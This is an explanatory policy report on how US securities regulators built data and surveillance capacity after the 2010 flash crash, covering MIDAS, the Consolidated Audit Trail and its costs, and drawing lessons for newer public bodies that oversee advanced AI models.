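# How Public Bodies Build the Technical Capacity to Oversee Advanced AI: Lessons from Securities Regulators

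## The 2010 flash crash and the bodies that oversee markets and AI

Securities regulators are public bodies that write and enforce the rules for trading in shares and related contracts. Much of that trading is now algorithmic, meaning a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders. For the past sixteen years, regulators have had to buy data, write software and hire technical staff to keep track of it. Newer public bodies oversee advanced AI by testing models, supervising the companies that develop them, or enforcing rules on those companies. They too need technical capacity: records of what the systems did, tools to read those records, staff who understand both, and often the legal power to obtain the records.

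Securities regulators have been building technical capacity for longer than the bodies that oversee AI, and much of their record is public, including the costs and the failures. Accounts of it usually start with 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The regulators needed almost five months to work out what had happened.

### Who oversees US markets

Two federal agencies divide market oversight by product. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress created in 1934, oversees the markets in shares and in options on shares. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), created in 1974, oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The CFTC therefore oversees a future on an index of large companies, while the SEC oversees a fund that holds those companies' shares, even though traders treat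 the two as near substitutes.

The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an association of brokers, do much of the routine policing of the industry. The law requires these self-regulatory organizations (SROs) to police their own members under SEC supervision. The SEC's release *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) describes how the SROs and the SEC divided the work at the time. An SRO searched the records of its own market for signs of manipulation or insider trading, opened an investigation when it found any, and wrote new rules for its members when a problem persisted. The SEC used market data in most of its own investigations, and also to choose which firms to examine and to reconstruct unusual events.

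But the SROs held the data. Most of them kept an audit trail, a chronological record of each order's entry, routing, changes, and execution or cancellation. The SEC had no direct access to these records, and getting an answer to a request could take days or weeks.

By contrast, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission each supervise trading in both shares and futures.

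### The crash

At about 2:40 p.m. on 6 May 2010, two products that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies lost 5% of their value in five minutes, then recovered within the next ten minutes. They were the E-Mini, a futures contract, and SPY, a fund whose shares trade on the stock exchanges. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

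Many individual shares fell further, while the index products were already recovering. The SEC recorded that more than 300 stocks and funds fell by over 60%, and some that had traded at $30 or more sold for a penny or less. Even a company as well known as Procter & Gamble was down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Prices were roughly back to normal by the end of the day.

Staff of the two agencies investigated together, releasing preliminary findings on 18 May and a full report on 30 September. Both are on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. The full report attributed the fall to an already nervous market and one very large order. At 2:32 an investment firm, which the staff did not name, began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The press widely reported that the firm was Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. Waddell & Reed said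 that it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt anything.

The firm left the selling to a program. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. On a calm day such a rule spreads out a large sale, but on 6 May it concentrated the selling. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first and built up a net holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they quickly sold about 2,000 of them. This kind of trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster, although few of the new trades came from anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

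Meanwhile, standing offers to buy E-Mini contracts were running out. Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the analysis, said in his speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010) that these offers covered about 100,000 contracts in the morning, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, about 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later. The shortage of buyers then spread to shares. Trading firms told the SEC that they cut back or stopped trading because prices had moved so fast that they hit their internal risk limits, or because they suspected a fault in their data.

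How much the one order was to blame is less certain than headlines at the time suggested. Half of the 75,000 contracts were sold after 2:45, when the price was rising again, and Berman acknowledged that the individual sales did not line up with all of the price moves. The staff's case rested on how the order changed other traders' behavior. Five years later, US prosecutors charged a London trader over misleading orders in the same contract on the day of the crash, which the staff report had not mentioned.

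After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel every trade at a price more than 60% away from the last normal one. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades, including purchases at a penny a share, but let purchases at half price stand. Traders had not known during the afternoon what the cutoff would be, and the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges later wrote more objective standards for such cancellations.

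### Why the reconstruction took almost five months

The E-Mini trades on a single exchange, and the CFTC had the relevant data within weeks. By early July its staff had analyzed the contract's full order book, the list of all unfilled buy and sell orders. The SEC then had to find out whether buyers had also withdrawn from the stock market, and whether they had done so before buyers withdrew from the futures market. If so, the explanation based on the large sell order would have been wrong, or at least incomplete.

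Shares traded on dozens of venues. According to Berman, a dedicated SEC team started in June, spent three months solely on assembling the data, and had it all in one database only in mid-August. The SEC later said that getting an accurate picture of the order books took nearly five months, about the whole time between the crash and the final report.

The staff first tried to combine the audit trails. FINRA had one, several exchanges had their own, and each options exchange kept its records in a different format. FINRA's, the largest, left out activity on the exchanges and the orders that market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell) placed for their own accounts. The staff could link records well enough to follow the trades in one stock over a given period, but they could not rebuild the order books of thousands of stocks because they could not reliably spot duplicates. An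 order that a broker passed to an exchange might appear in two sets of records, and without a shared order number the staff could not be sure whether it was one order or two.

The staff gave up on the audit trails for this purpose and used order-book data from the four exchanges that could supply it. The data came to 5.3 billion records, and testing even a small change to how the team merged them took significant computer time. The finished reconstruction covered an estimated 90% of the day's orders and trades.

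The SEC staff also found that they could not put events from different sources in the right order, because firms' clocks did not match closely enough. FINRA's *OATS Clock Synchronization FAQ* allowed a firm's clock to differ from the national time standard by up to one second, so two compliant firms' clocks could be two seconds apart, a very long time for programs that trade in milliseconds. People at the exchanges warned the staff that a reconstruction to the millisecond was impossible. The staff settled for minute-by-minute totals, which Berman thought were enough to study the supply of buyers, though he acknowledged that they could hide brief events. FINRA did not move to cut the tolerance to 50 milliseconds until 2016, according to the Federal Register notice on Justia (2016).

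The audit trails also did not name customers, only the broker that handled each order. To identify the customer, an official had to ask brokers for "blue sheets", records of completed trades that include customer identities. Blue sheets gave the date of a trade but not the time, they left out orders that had not led to a trade, and the same customer could appear under different names at different brokers. Reconstructing one day's trading in one stock could take hundreds of requests. The SEC admitted that investigators sometimes skipped establishing when trades had occurred because it took too long.

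FINRA and the exchange group NYSE Euronext told the SEC that the audit trail the exchanges shared did not capture orders away from the best current price, meaning offers to buy for less than the highest bid or to sell for more than the lowest asking price. This was the gap that mattered most on 6 May. In the E-Mini, the supply of orders close to the current price stayed steady through the morning and most of the afternoon, and the collapse showed up only in orders further from that price. An analyst who could see only the best-priced orders would have seen a healthy market until shortly before it failed.

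The data left some questions open, so teams of 20 or more SEC staff also interviewed trading firms and exchanges through the summer. At the peak they held three or four interviews a day, each lasting several hours. They had expected to hear about two of the leading theories from May: the New York Stock Exchange's price limits, which had interrupted trading in some shares, and exchanges that had stopped sending orders to a rival during the crash. The firms that had withdrawn from the market said that neither was the reason.

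The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* quotes Senator Ted Kaufman's complaint that "we don't have a black box on our markets." When he said this, the SEC had already proposed one, a single database of orders that became the Consolidated Audit Trail. The SEC probably began drafting the proposal before the crash, since it published it so soon afterward, on 26 May 2010. Berman said that with such a database he could have given his speech months sooner.

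In The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, Adam Sussman of the research firm TABB Group observed that nothing in the staff report suggested the SEC could have softened the crash if it had had the database. He said the SEC might have finished the report in a few weeks, but he was not sure that this was worth $4 billion, the agency's first estimate of the cost. He was right that the database would not have softened the crash, because a record that officials read the next day cannot stop a fall that lasts five minutes. Pausing trading could do so, and it needed no new database. Within weeks the SEC approved a trial in which exchanges paused trading in any large stock that moved 10% in five minutes. But the missing records delayed the investigation, and in the meantime neither the regulators nor the public knew whether the crash would happen again or which rule might prevent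 it.

### Knight Capital and two rules on controls

Other rules placed the safeguard inside the firms and exchanges. The Market Access Rule is the one people most often connect with the flash crash, but the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) proposed it in January 2010, before the crash. The SEC adopted it that November. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The SEC's guide for small firms, *Rule 15c3-5*, adds that the broker must control these checks itself and review them every year, and that its chief executive must certify them.

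The rule had been in force for about a year when a software fault at Knight Capital, a large US broker, tested it. On 1 August 2012 Knight's order-routing software sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The SEC (2013) traced the fault to a function that Knight no longer used but had left in the software. The firm had unknowingly broken that function in 2005 when it moved a piece of code, and in late July 2012 a botched installation of new code switched it back on. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. Knight traded 397 million shares and lost over $460 million.

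Before the market opened, one of Knight's own systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that pointed to the error, but nobody acted on them. The firm also lacked a simple control comparing the orders that left the router with the orders that had gone in. Fourteen months after the accident, Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the Market Access Rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost the firm. The rule gave the SEC a clear ground for punishing Knight, but it had been up to Knight to make sure the checks existed and worked before the accident.

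The SEC adopted Regulation SCI (for Systems Compliance and Integrity) in November 2014, after what Bracewell's *SEC Adopts Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* describes as a number of high-profile events, including the flash crash. It requires exchanges, clearing agencies and some other trading venues to keep their computer systems sound, correct faults, and notify the SEC and their members when something goes wrong. The SEC had previously relied on a voluntary review program, according to Davis Polk's *SEC Adopts Regulation SCI to Strengthen Securities Market Infrastructure*, so the regulation made existing practice mandatory and widened its scope. It did not cover brokers such as Knight. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in June 2025, as LexBlog's *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (2025) reported.

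### The bodies that oversee AI

In November 2023 the British and US governments announced AI safety institutes within days of each other, and both have since renamed theirs. The institutes mainly test models, in many cases before release, and publish research on testing methods. The European Union and two US states went further and passed laws that bind developers.

| Body | Founded | Parent body | Can it compel anything? |
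|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No. Developers give access by agreement. |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce | No. Developers give access by agreement. |
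| EU AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | Yes, under the EU's AI Act, for general-purpose AI models. |
| California: Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Existing offices, with AI duties under a law of September 2025 | State government | Yes. Large developers must report serious safety incidents, and the Attorney General can seek penalties. |
| New York: AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Created by a law of December 2025 | Department of Financial Services | Yes, once the law takes effect in January 2027. |

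New York placed its office inside a financial regulator that supervises banks and insurers. California assigned incident reports to the agency that handles earthquakes and wildfires. Both choices are understandable for a state that wants to start quickly, but the staff who receive the reports work for organizations built for other purposes.

### Where the two fields differ

After the 2010 flash crash, the SEC could not see what had happened in its own market, although it had ample formal authority over share trading. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem more generally: a state may have authority over a digital system but lack the technical means to use it, and a regulator can demand transparency without being able to judge whether it has received any. The securities regulators spent the following years trying to close that gap.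 Each thing they bought or built to do so had a price and a result, and each raises the question of whether the AI bodies have an equivalent and whether they need one.

Comparisons of this sort have been popular but call for some caution. In *New rules?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Davies and Smakman (2024) compared AI with medicines, financial services and climate policy. They found shared features, such as opaque systems, fast-moving products and a few powerful companies, but warned that none of the three fields corresponds neatly to AI. They also noted that British regulatory regimes developed over time in response to harm, which fits the American history above. Their work on finance, however, covered consumer protection and financial stability, not the surveillance of trading.

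For surveillance, markets and AI differ most in their records. An order has a price, a size, a time and the name of a security. The exchanges recorded these in different ways, and those differences alone took the SEC a summer to work through, but everyone agreed on what an order was. There is no such agreement about the behavior of an AI model. Its output may be an essay, a computer program or a long series of actions on other people's websites, and the same request can produce a different result the next time. Whether an answer is dangerous often depends on who asked and why. An AI body can require or request logs, but it has far fewer conventions to help it decide what to look for in them.

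The AI bodies also have less help from the law. When the SEC set out to find manipulators, it could rely on a basic statute from 1934 that expressly forbids wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to create a false impression of activity. The regulators knew what they were looking for but lacked the data to find it. The EU's AI Act dates from 2024 and the two state laws from 2025, so the AI bodies are building their tools while lawyers are still working out what counts as a violation.

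AI may be easier to oversee than securities markets in one respect, because there are fewer firms. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 brokers, whereas perhaps a dozen companies develop the most capable AI models, so a small public body could hope to know each of them well. But trading is concentrated too, which weakens the contrast. By Berman's count, 17 high-frequency firms accounted for between 40% and 50% of the dollar volume in shares on the day of the crash. Having few firms also makes it harder to spot unusual behavior by comparison. Market surveillance relies partly on finding brokers whose orders differ from everyone else's, and a dozen developers with different products offer little to compare. Where access depends on agreement, a public body could also lose much of its information after a quarrel with one developer.

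Finally, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, the exchange and the clearing house all have a record of a trade, so an investigator who distrusts one record can check it against another. But the company that runs an AI model usually has the fullest record of what the model did.

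## MIDAS, the market-data system the SEC rented from a trading firm

After the flash crash, the SEC's quickest way to get better data was to rent a system that a trading firm had already built. The Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS), in use since early 2013, collects and stores the data feeds that exchanges sell to traders and lets SEC staff search them. According to American Banker's *SEC to monitor stock markets in real time*, the SEC asked for proposals at the end of 2011, had chosen Tradeworx by July 2012 and agreed to pay $2.5 million for the first year. Tradeworx was a New Jersey firm of 45 people that also ran a hedge fund and a high-frequency trading business.

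The project moved fast because the data feeds were already on sale, so the SEC did not have to write a rule and brokers did not have to change their systems. Tradeworx had already built the software and would host it, so there were no development costs. Berman, who led the project for the SEC, said the agency needed a supplier whose system was "ready out of the box." The SEC had also considered building its own database but concluded that this would take several years and cost millions of dollars more, according to the New York Times article *To Regulate Rapid Traders, S.E.C. Turns to One of Them* (2012).

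### How the system works

MIDAS takes in two kinds of data on shares. One is the consolidated tape, the official public record that combines data from all the exchanges. It gives the price and size of trades and the best bid and offer on each exchange, though in 2013 it still left out most trades of fewer than 100 shares. The other is each exchange's own feed, which carries every displayed order at any price, along with each later change, cancellation and trade. Before MIDAS, the SEC relied on the tape, while sophisticated trading firms routinely bought the exchanges' feeds and got the data milliseconds earlier.

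MIDAS collects about a billion records a day from the own feeds of 13 stock exchanges, according to the SEC's web page *MIDAS* (2024). It also collects data on options and futures. Each record is time-stamped to the millionth of a second. The SEC's contract notice *Intent to Sole Source MIDAS* (2017) required the supplier to stamp messages consistently. Consistent stamping addresses much of the trouble that mismatched clocks caused in 2010.

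The supplier keeps the records on cloud servers, so SEC staff can use as much computing power as a large search requires. They can analyze 100 billion records at a time, enough to cover thousands of stocks over six months or more. The flash crash reconstruction used only about a twentieth as many.

The software rebuilds an order book by applying every message in chronological order, up to the moment the analyst chooses. The invented example below follows one stock on one exchange, starting from an empty book.

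| Microseconds after 10:00 | Message on the exchange's own feed | Change on the public tape in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Order A: buy 300 shares at $20.00 | Best bid is now 300 at $20.00 |
| 240 | Order B: buy 500 at $19.99 | None |
| 310 | Order C: buy 2,000 at $19.95 | None |
| 450 | Order D: sell 400 at $20.02 | Best offer is now 400 at $20.02 |
| 520 | Order E: sell 1,000 at $20.05 | None |
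| 900 | A buyer takes 60 shares of order D | Best offer shrinks, with no trade reported |
| 1,300 | The trader behind order C cancels it | None |

These messages produce the following order book.

| Price | Side | Shares after the fifth message | Shares after the seventh message |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.05 | Sell | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $20.02 | Sell | 400 | 340 |
| $20.00 | Buy | 300 | 300 |
| $19.99 | Buy | 500 | 500 |
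| $19.95 | Buy | 2,000 | 0 |

The number of shares traders were offering to buy fell from 2,800 to 800. Someone watching the tape would have seen the same best bid throughout, 300 shares at $20.00. They would also have seen the best offer shrink without knowing whether somebody had bought shares or the seller had reduced the order. Buyers withdrew in much the same way on 6 May 2010, but on a far larger scale.

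The SEC expected about two dozen people in four divisions to use MIDAS at first, mostly programmers who understood markets and could write their own queries. Staff can use it to study "mini flash crashes", in which a stock drops 3% or 5% within seconds and then recovers. They can also search millions of orders for cancellations that coincide with price moves, or check whether traders cancel orders in a fund at the same time as orders in the shares it holds. Charles Collver, an SEC economist, said in *SEC Has MIDAS Touch* (Flanagan, 2014) that gathering the data for such a study now took a few days or less.

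Six months after MIDAS launched, Berman said the SEC would use it to understand how markets work, not to watch them continuously. Its feeds arrive in real time, which is how press reports described the system. In FinTech Futures' *SEC hopes for Midas touch from HFT surveillance system*, he explained that continuous monitoring is difficult because software that flags the most unusual 0.1% of a billion records produces a million flags, most of them meaningless.

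### What the feeds leave out

MIDAS cannot show who placed an order, because the feeds that exchanges sell do not identify traders. In the example above, the MIDAS record would be the same whether one trader or two placed orders C and D. If one trader placed both, the large bid might have been meant to make the stock look popular, and the trader cancelled it soon after selling some shares. That would be consistent with spoofing, which means misleading others by placing orders with the intent to cancel them. If two unrelated traders placed the orders, nothing about them is suspicious.

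MIDAS also omits undisplayed orders. Exchanges let traders hide orders, and MIDAS records these only when a trade executes against them. It also misses orders in dark pools, which are private venues that do not display orders, though the resulting trades do reach the tape. The gap was large. Lauer (2012) put the exchanges' share of stock trading at 65% to 75% in *Computerized Trading*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Dark pools and brokers that filled orders in-house handled the rest.

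Themis Trading's *We Have Some Questions For The SEC On Their New Surveillance Plans* (2013) made both points soon after the launch. Themis, a broker critical of high-frequency trading, thought MIDAS "better than nothing" but unable to catch many abuses. Because MIDAS did not identify the parties to trades, Berman planned for staff to spot something odd in it and look up the parties the next day in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which did not yet exist.

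### The dispute over Tradeworx

The SEC got its system for monitoring high-frequency trading from a high-frequency trading firm it regulated. David Lauer, who had worked as an analyst at two other such firms, told the Senate subcommittee that the arrangement was like a fox guarding a hen house. He said in an interview that "you don't rely on the subject of your study" to build the instrument for studying it. Lauer had interests of his own, since he was then advising a company building a rival trading venue. Themis asked why the SEC had not picked a more independent firm, and whether it had invited Nanex, a data company already documenting sudden price swings in individual stocks.

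Berman replied that the SEC was buying only data feeds, which were the same no matter who supplied them. The agency said it had looked at other bids. Manoj Narang, the chief executive of Tradeworx, argued that any false data would be obvious. He added that only high-speed trading firms had the technology.

Berman's reply about the feeds is a good one, because the exchanges sell the same data to many customers. The SEC could have checked a suspicious record against another copy, and Tradeworx would have risked a great deal by tampering. Neither Lauer nor Themis accused it of doing so. But Tradeworx also designed the software and sent its experts to Washington to train the staff, which gave a regulated firm some influence over how the regulator learned to study the market. The firm had views on the rules, too. In *Tradeworx Talks Market Structure* (Flanagan, 2014), its chief strategist said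 that it shared its ideas and technology "to help regulators better formulate policy." Berman's answer did not address that kind of influence, which would be much harder to detect than a false price.

### From Tradeworx to MayStreet

By 2017 the SEC called MIDAS "operations-critical" and wanted to renew the contract without a competition. It said Tradeworx was the only available source because the system had to include time-stamped data going back to 2008. That was several years before the SEC became a customer. Any rival had one week to prove it held historical data identical to Tradeworx's. The SEC awarded the new contract on 22 September 2017, according to its later notice *Amend J&A for Market Information Analytics System Data (MIDAS)* (2021).

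MIDAS next changed suppliers when Thesys Technologies, which had grown out of Tradeworx, sold the unit that ran it to MayStreet, a New York data company, and the SEC transferred the contract. MayStreet announced that it had taken over on 1 November 2019. It installed its own feed-capture technology but kept the existing storage and access software for the time being so that SEC staff could keep working. MayStreet sold data to trading firms but was not one itself, so the sale removed most of the original conflict of interest, seven years after critics had raised it.

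The SEC did look for alternatives, publishing a request for information, *Market Information and Data Analytics System (MIDAS)* (2021), in December 2021 and another notice the following April. In January 2023 it again awarded the contract without competition, by which time the system's scope had grown to include cryptocurrencies. The SEC's *Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS)* (2023) gives much the same reason as in 2017, that no other vendor had the historical data and the precise time stamps. OrangeSlices' *Contract Award* lists a total value of $21.7 million, a first commitment of $4.8 million and one bidder.

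MayStreet still holds that contract, but the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) has owned the company since 31 May 2022. *Verified Complaint* (Flannery, 2025), a lawsuit against LSEG by MayStreet's co-founder Patrick Flannery, describes a call about the sale with a senior SEC official roughly a week before the companies signed. Flannery alleges that LSEG then withheld new data feeds and sales staff from the business, and he quotes an LSEG executive as writing that the "business case has failed spectacularly." LSEG "strongly refutes" the claims, according to WatersTechnology's *MayStreet founder sues LSEG for fraud, breach of contract*. The suit concerns money owed to the sellers and does not allege that MIDAS got worse. Even so, the SEC has little control over how much a new owner invests in a business the agency depends on.

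### What the SEC published from MIDAS

In October 2013 the SEC opened a public website with statistics from MIDAS. Its chair, Mary Jo White, said the site would focus the debate on "data and analysis rather than anecdote" (Route Fifty, *SEC website offers window into stock market analytics*, 2013). The site gave users figures they mostly could not get from the tape. They could chart how many orders traders cancelled for each one that led to a trade, how much trading took place against hidden orders, and how long quotes lasted, from a millionth of a second to a day.

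SEC staff went on to use the data for research. The SEC's *Market Structure* page lists a 2014 paper on trading in small companies, and studies of the New York Stock Exchange's suspension of trading on 8 July 2015 and the sharp price swings of 24 August 2015. Academics also use the data. WRDS, a research data service at the Wharton School, offers free MIDAS figures for more than 8,000 securities.

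Supporters and critics of high-frequency trading could now argue about the same statistics. FIA PTG (2013), a trade group for firms that trade with their own money, welcomed the website and said that many of the disputes were "empirical questions." Berman used the data to challenge the case against high-frequency trading. Critics focused on how the SEC calculated its figures. Just before the release, Themis Trading asked the SEC not to average cancellation rates over the day, since the rate a minute after the opening might be quite different from the rate at lunchtime. It also wanted separate figures for large and small companies.

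These arguments were better than those of 2010, but the data could not settle them. Because MIDAS does not identify traders, it cannot show which orders came from high-frequency firms. WRDS describes ratios such as cancellations per trade as proxies, or indirect measures, for high-frequency trading. It is also hard to identify a trading rule that the SEC changed because of MIDAS. In early 2013 the SEC's chair expected the system to inform two proposals, a minimum lifetime for quotes and a trial of wider price steps. MIDAS more clearly affected the debate, since anyone making a claim about cancelled orders could now expect somebody to check it.

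### What the SEC gained and gave up

The SEC paid $2.5 million and took about a year to move from the public tape to roughly the same market data as the firms it regulated. If it had built its own system, it would have waited several more years for that data. While the CAT was still a plan, the staff also learned from using MIDAS what they could and could not do with exchange data.

In return, the SEC lost much of its freedom to change supplier. The historical archive mattered more each year, and the agency apparently had no copy it could hand to a competitor. It could have asked for one in the first contract, when it still had other bidders. The SEC had no competing offer to compare with the incumbent's price in 2017 or 2023.

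An AI oversight body could rent software just as quickly, but it would have much less data to put into it. Exchanges were already selling a standard record of every displayed order because traders needed one to do business. AI developers sell the use of their models, and there is no comparable market in records of what those models do for other customers. No exchange sold traders' identities either, so the SEC had to order the industry to report them.

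## The Consolidated Audit Trail: design, delays, cost and control

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database that records orders and trades in US stocks and listed options across all markets. Unlike MIDAS, it includes hidden orders, orders in dark pools and orders that a broker never sends to an exchange, and it can link orders from the same customer. The SEC could not rent such a system because nobody had the data. It had to require every exchange and broker to report in one format, and it left the SROs (the exchanges and FINRA) to build the database. They declared it finished twelve years after the SEC adopted the rule requiring it.

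### What brokers and exchanges report

A broker reports when it receives an order from a customer or creates one itself, and again whenever it sends the order elsewhere, changes it, cancels it or trades against it. A broker or exchange that receives an order from another firm also reports receiving it. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), which asked the public how the system should change, says the aim is to let regulators retrieve the full history of any order.

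When one broker passes an order to another, the CAT receives two reports of the same transfer. In 2010, the SEC tried to merge the existing audit trails and failed because of duplicates like these. In the CAT, both reports carry the same number for the transfer, and the software uses that number to join them.

Order D in the MIDAS example, an offer to sell 400 shares at $20.02, illustrates this. MIDAS would have only the exchange's messages about it. Suppose the customer gave the order to a small broker, which used a larger broker to reach the exchange. The CAT would receive at least the following reports, in which the numbers are invented.

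| Who reports | What happened | Numbers in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Broker 1 | Received a customer's order to sell 400 shares at $20.02 | Order 71, and a code for the account |
| Broker 1 | Sent the order to Broker 2 | Order 71, transfer R5 |
| Broker 2 | Received the order | Transfer R5, order 902 |
| Broker 2 | Sent the order to the exchange | Order 902, transfer R8 |
| Exchange | Accepted the order | Transfer R8, order X33 |
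| Exchange | Sold 60 of the shares | Order X33, and the number of the buyer's order |

Broker 1 may have no record of X33, the exchange's number for the order. But the software can follow the shared numbers from 71 to R5, then to 902, R8 and finally X33. The plan for the CAT calls this a daisy chain. FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the database, then gives all six reports a single identifier, so an analyst who finds one can call up the rest. If the customer cancelled the remaining 340 shares, the firms would report that too, and the software would add it to the chain.

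The CAT can also show whether one trader placed both order D and order C, the large bid that disappeared soon afterward. A regulator with a specific reason can generate a customer code and use it to find one customer's orders across brokers and accounts. If C and D had the same code, investigators would have grounds to look into spoofing. They would then have to ask the broker for the customer's name, because the SEC has ended the CAT's collection of personal data.

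Accurate clocks matter less for joining reports than they did in 2010, but clock error still limits how finely an analyst can put events in order. The CAT plan requires brokers to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the national standard and exchanges to keep theirs within 100 microseconds. Clocks used only for orders handled by hand can be off by a second. Two brokers could therefore both comply while their clocks were 100 milliseconds apart. In the example, a buyer took part of order D less than half a millisecond after it reached the exchange. An analyst using the CAT could reliably put the events on that exchange in order, but often could not tell which of two brokers had acted first.

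### Errors and the five-day wait

The daisy chain breaks if a firm gets one number wrong. If Broker 2 reported transfer R6 instead of R5, the CAT could not match Broker 1's record of sending the order to Broker 2's record of receiving it. The software looks for unmatched records and returns them to the firms for correction.

The plan the SEC approved in 2016 set a timetable for this. For orders placed on a Monday, firms had to report by 8 a.m. on Tuesday and learned of any errors by noon. They had until 8 a.m. on Thursday to send corrections. From Tuesday afternoon, regulators could look at the uncorrected data, but they did not get the corrected and fully linked version until 8 a.m. the following Monday.

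The SEC's 2010 proposal would have required firms to report in real time. The final rule gave them until the next morning, which made reporting cheaper. Even on the plan's timetable, corrected records of the 6 May 2010 crash would have been ready by 13 May, three months before the SEC's team had assembled its own.

Even with the CAT, the SEC would still have needed the CFTC's records to study the E-Mini, where the large sell order was, because the CAT does not cover futures. The CAT also does not record why a firm stopped trading, which the staff learned from interviews.

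### Twelve years from rule to finished system

In July 2012, the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the SROs to create the CAT. They had to write a joint plan, get the SEC's approval, hire a builder and run the finished system. The SEC published the plan for comment in April 2016 and approved it that November, more than four years after adopting the rule.

In January 2017 the SROs chose Thesys Technologies, the offshoot of Tradeworx, to build the audit trail. FINRA had also bid for the work. The SROs missed the first deadline for reporting their own data, in November 2017, and began a year late. In early 2019 they ended the contract with Thesys and gave the work to FINRA, which created FINRA CAT to do it.

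Few companies had handled as much market data for a regulator as Thesys, which made it look like a sensible choice, but the CAT had less in common with MIDAS than it seemed to. MIDAS takes in a few ready-made feeds, whereas the builder of the CAT had to write instructions that thousands of brokers could follow, then find the mistakes in the data they sent. FINRA had done this kind of work for years with its own audit trail, OATS.

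In April 2020 the SEC allowed brokers to start reporting in five phases, the first of which began that June. FINRA shut down OATS in September 2021, after concluding that the CAT was accurate and reliable enough to replace it. On 15 July 2024 the SROs told the SEC that the CAT was fully implemented.

Much of the delay came from how the SEC divided the work. The SEC set the requirements but did not pay for them, so it had little reason to drop any that proved expensive. The SROs had to agree on a builder, a budget and detailed specifications, even though most compete for the same trades. An exchange that finished its part early gained little, because the database was of limited use until everyone else was reporting too.

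The SROs govern the CAT through an operating committee. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) puts their number at 29, but they represent fewer separate interests, because 21 of the 27 that the SEC listed in April 2026 belonged to four exchange groups (Cboe, Nasdaq, NYSE and MIAX). Brokers do much of the reporting and pay much of the cost, but they sit only on a non-voting advisory committee.

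By 2020 the project was years behind schedule. That year the SEC tried to speed it up by setting a deadline for each stage of the work and reducing the share of the cost that the SROs could recover from brokers if they were late.

It is hard to know whether the SEC would have built the audit trail faster on its own. It would have had to ask Congress for the money, and brokers would still have had to change their systems. But it could have settled disputes over the design itself instead of waiting for competitors to agree. An AI oversight body that told rival developers to build a shared database of incidents would also have to wait for them to agree, although it would have far fewer companies to deal with.

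### What the CAT costs

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million. Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chairman that year, said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

The main cause was that the CAT had to handle far more data than planned. The 2016 plan expected 58 billion records a day. The CAT received 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. In early 2026 it averaged 788 billion a day, nearly 150 times the number of records that the SEC's team spent the summer of 2010 assembling.

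Options account for much of the growth. Every stock has many options, with different prices and expiry dates, and market makers' programs update their quotes on all of them whenever the stock moves. SEC staff calculated that the median daily number of options quotes on the public feed rose almost 28-fold, from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

The cost per record has therefore fallen even though the total cost has risen. The table assumes 252 trading days a year and compares the first 2025 budget with the volume for 2024, the last full year before that budget.

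| | 2016 estimate | First 2025 budget | Latest 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $55.8 million | $248 million | $147 million |
| Records per day | 58 billion | 611 billion | 788 billion |
| Records per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion | 199 trillion |
| Cost per million records | $3.82 | $1.61 | $0.74 |

The CAT now handles almost 14 times the planned volume for about 2.6 times the planned cost. At the 2016 cost per record, the current volume would cost about $760 million a year. The comparison is rough, because the planned volume was given in "records" and later volumes are given in "events", and a busy start to 2026 may not be typical of the year. But the cost per million has fallen by about 80%, which is too much for those differences to explain.

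The SEC's critics may still have been right about the total, because somebody has to pay the whole bill however little each record costs. The SEC could also have asked earlier whether it needed every options quote processed to the same standard as a customer's order. The budget covers only the central database. Brokers also pay for the staff and software that produce their reports, and in 2016 the SEC expected that to cost the industry far more than the database.

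### Where the savings came from

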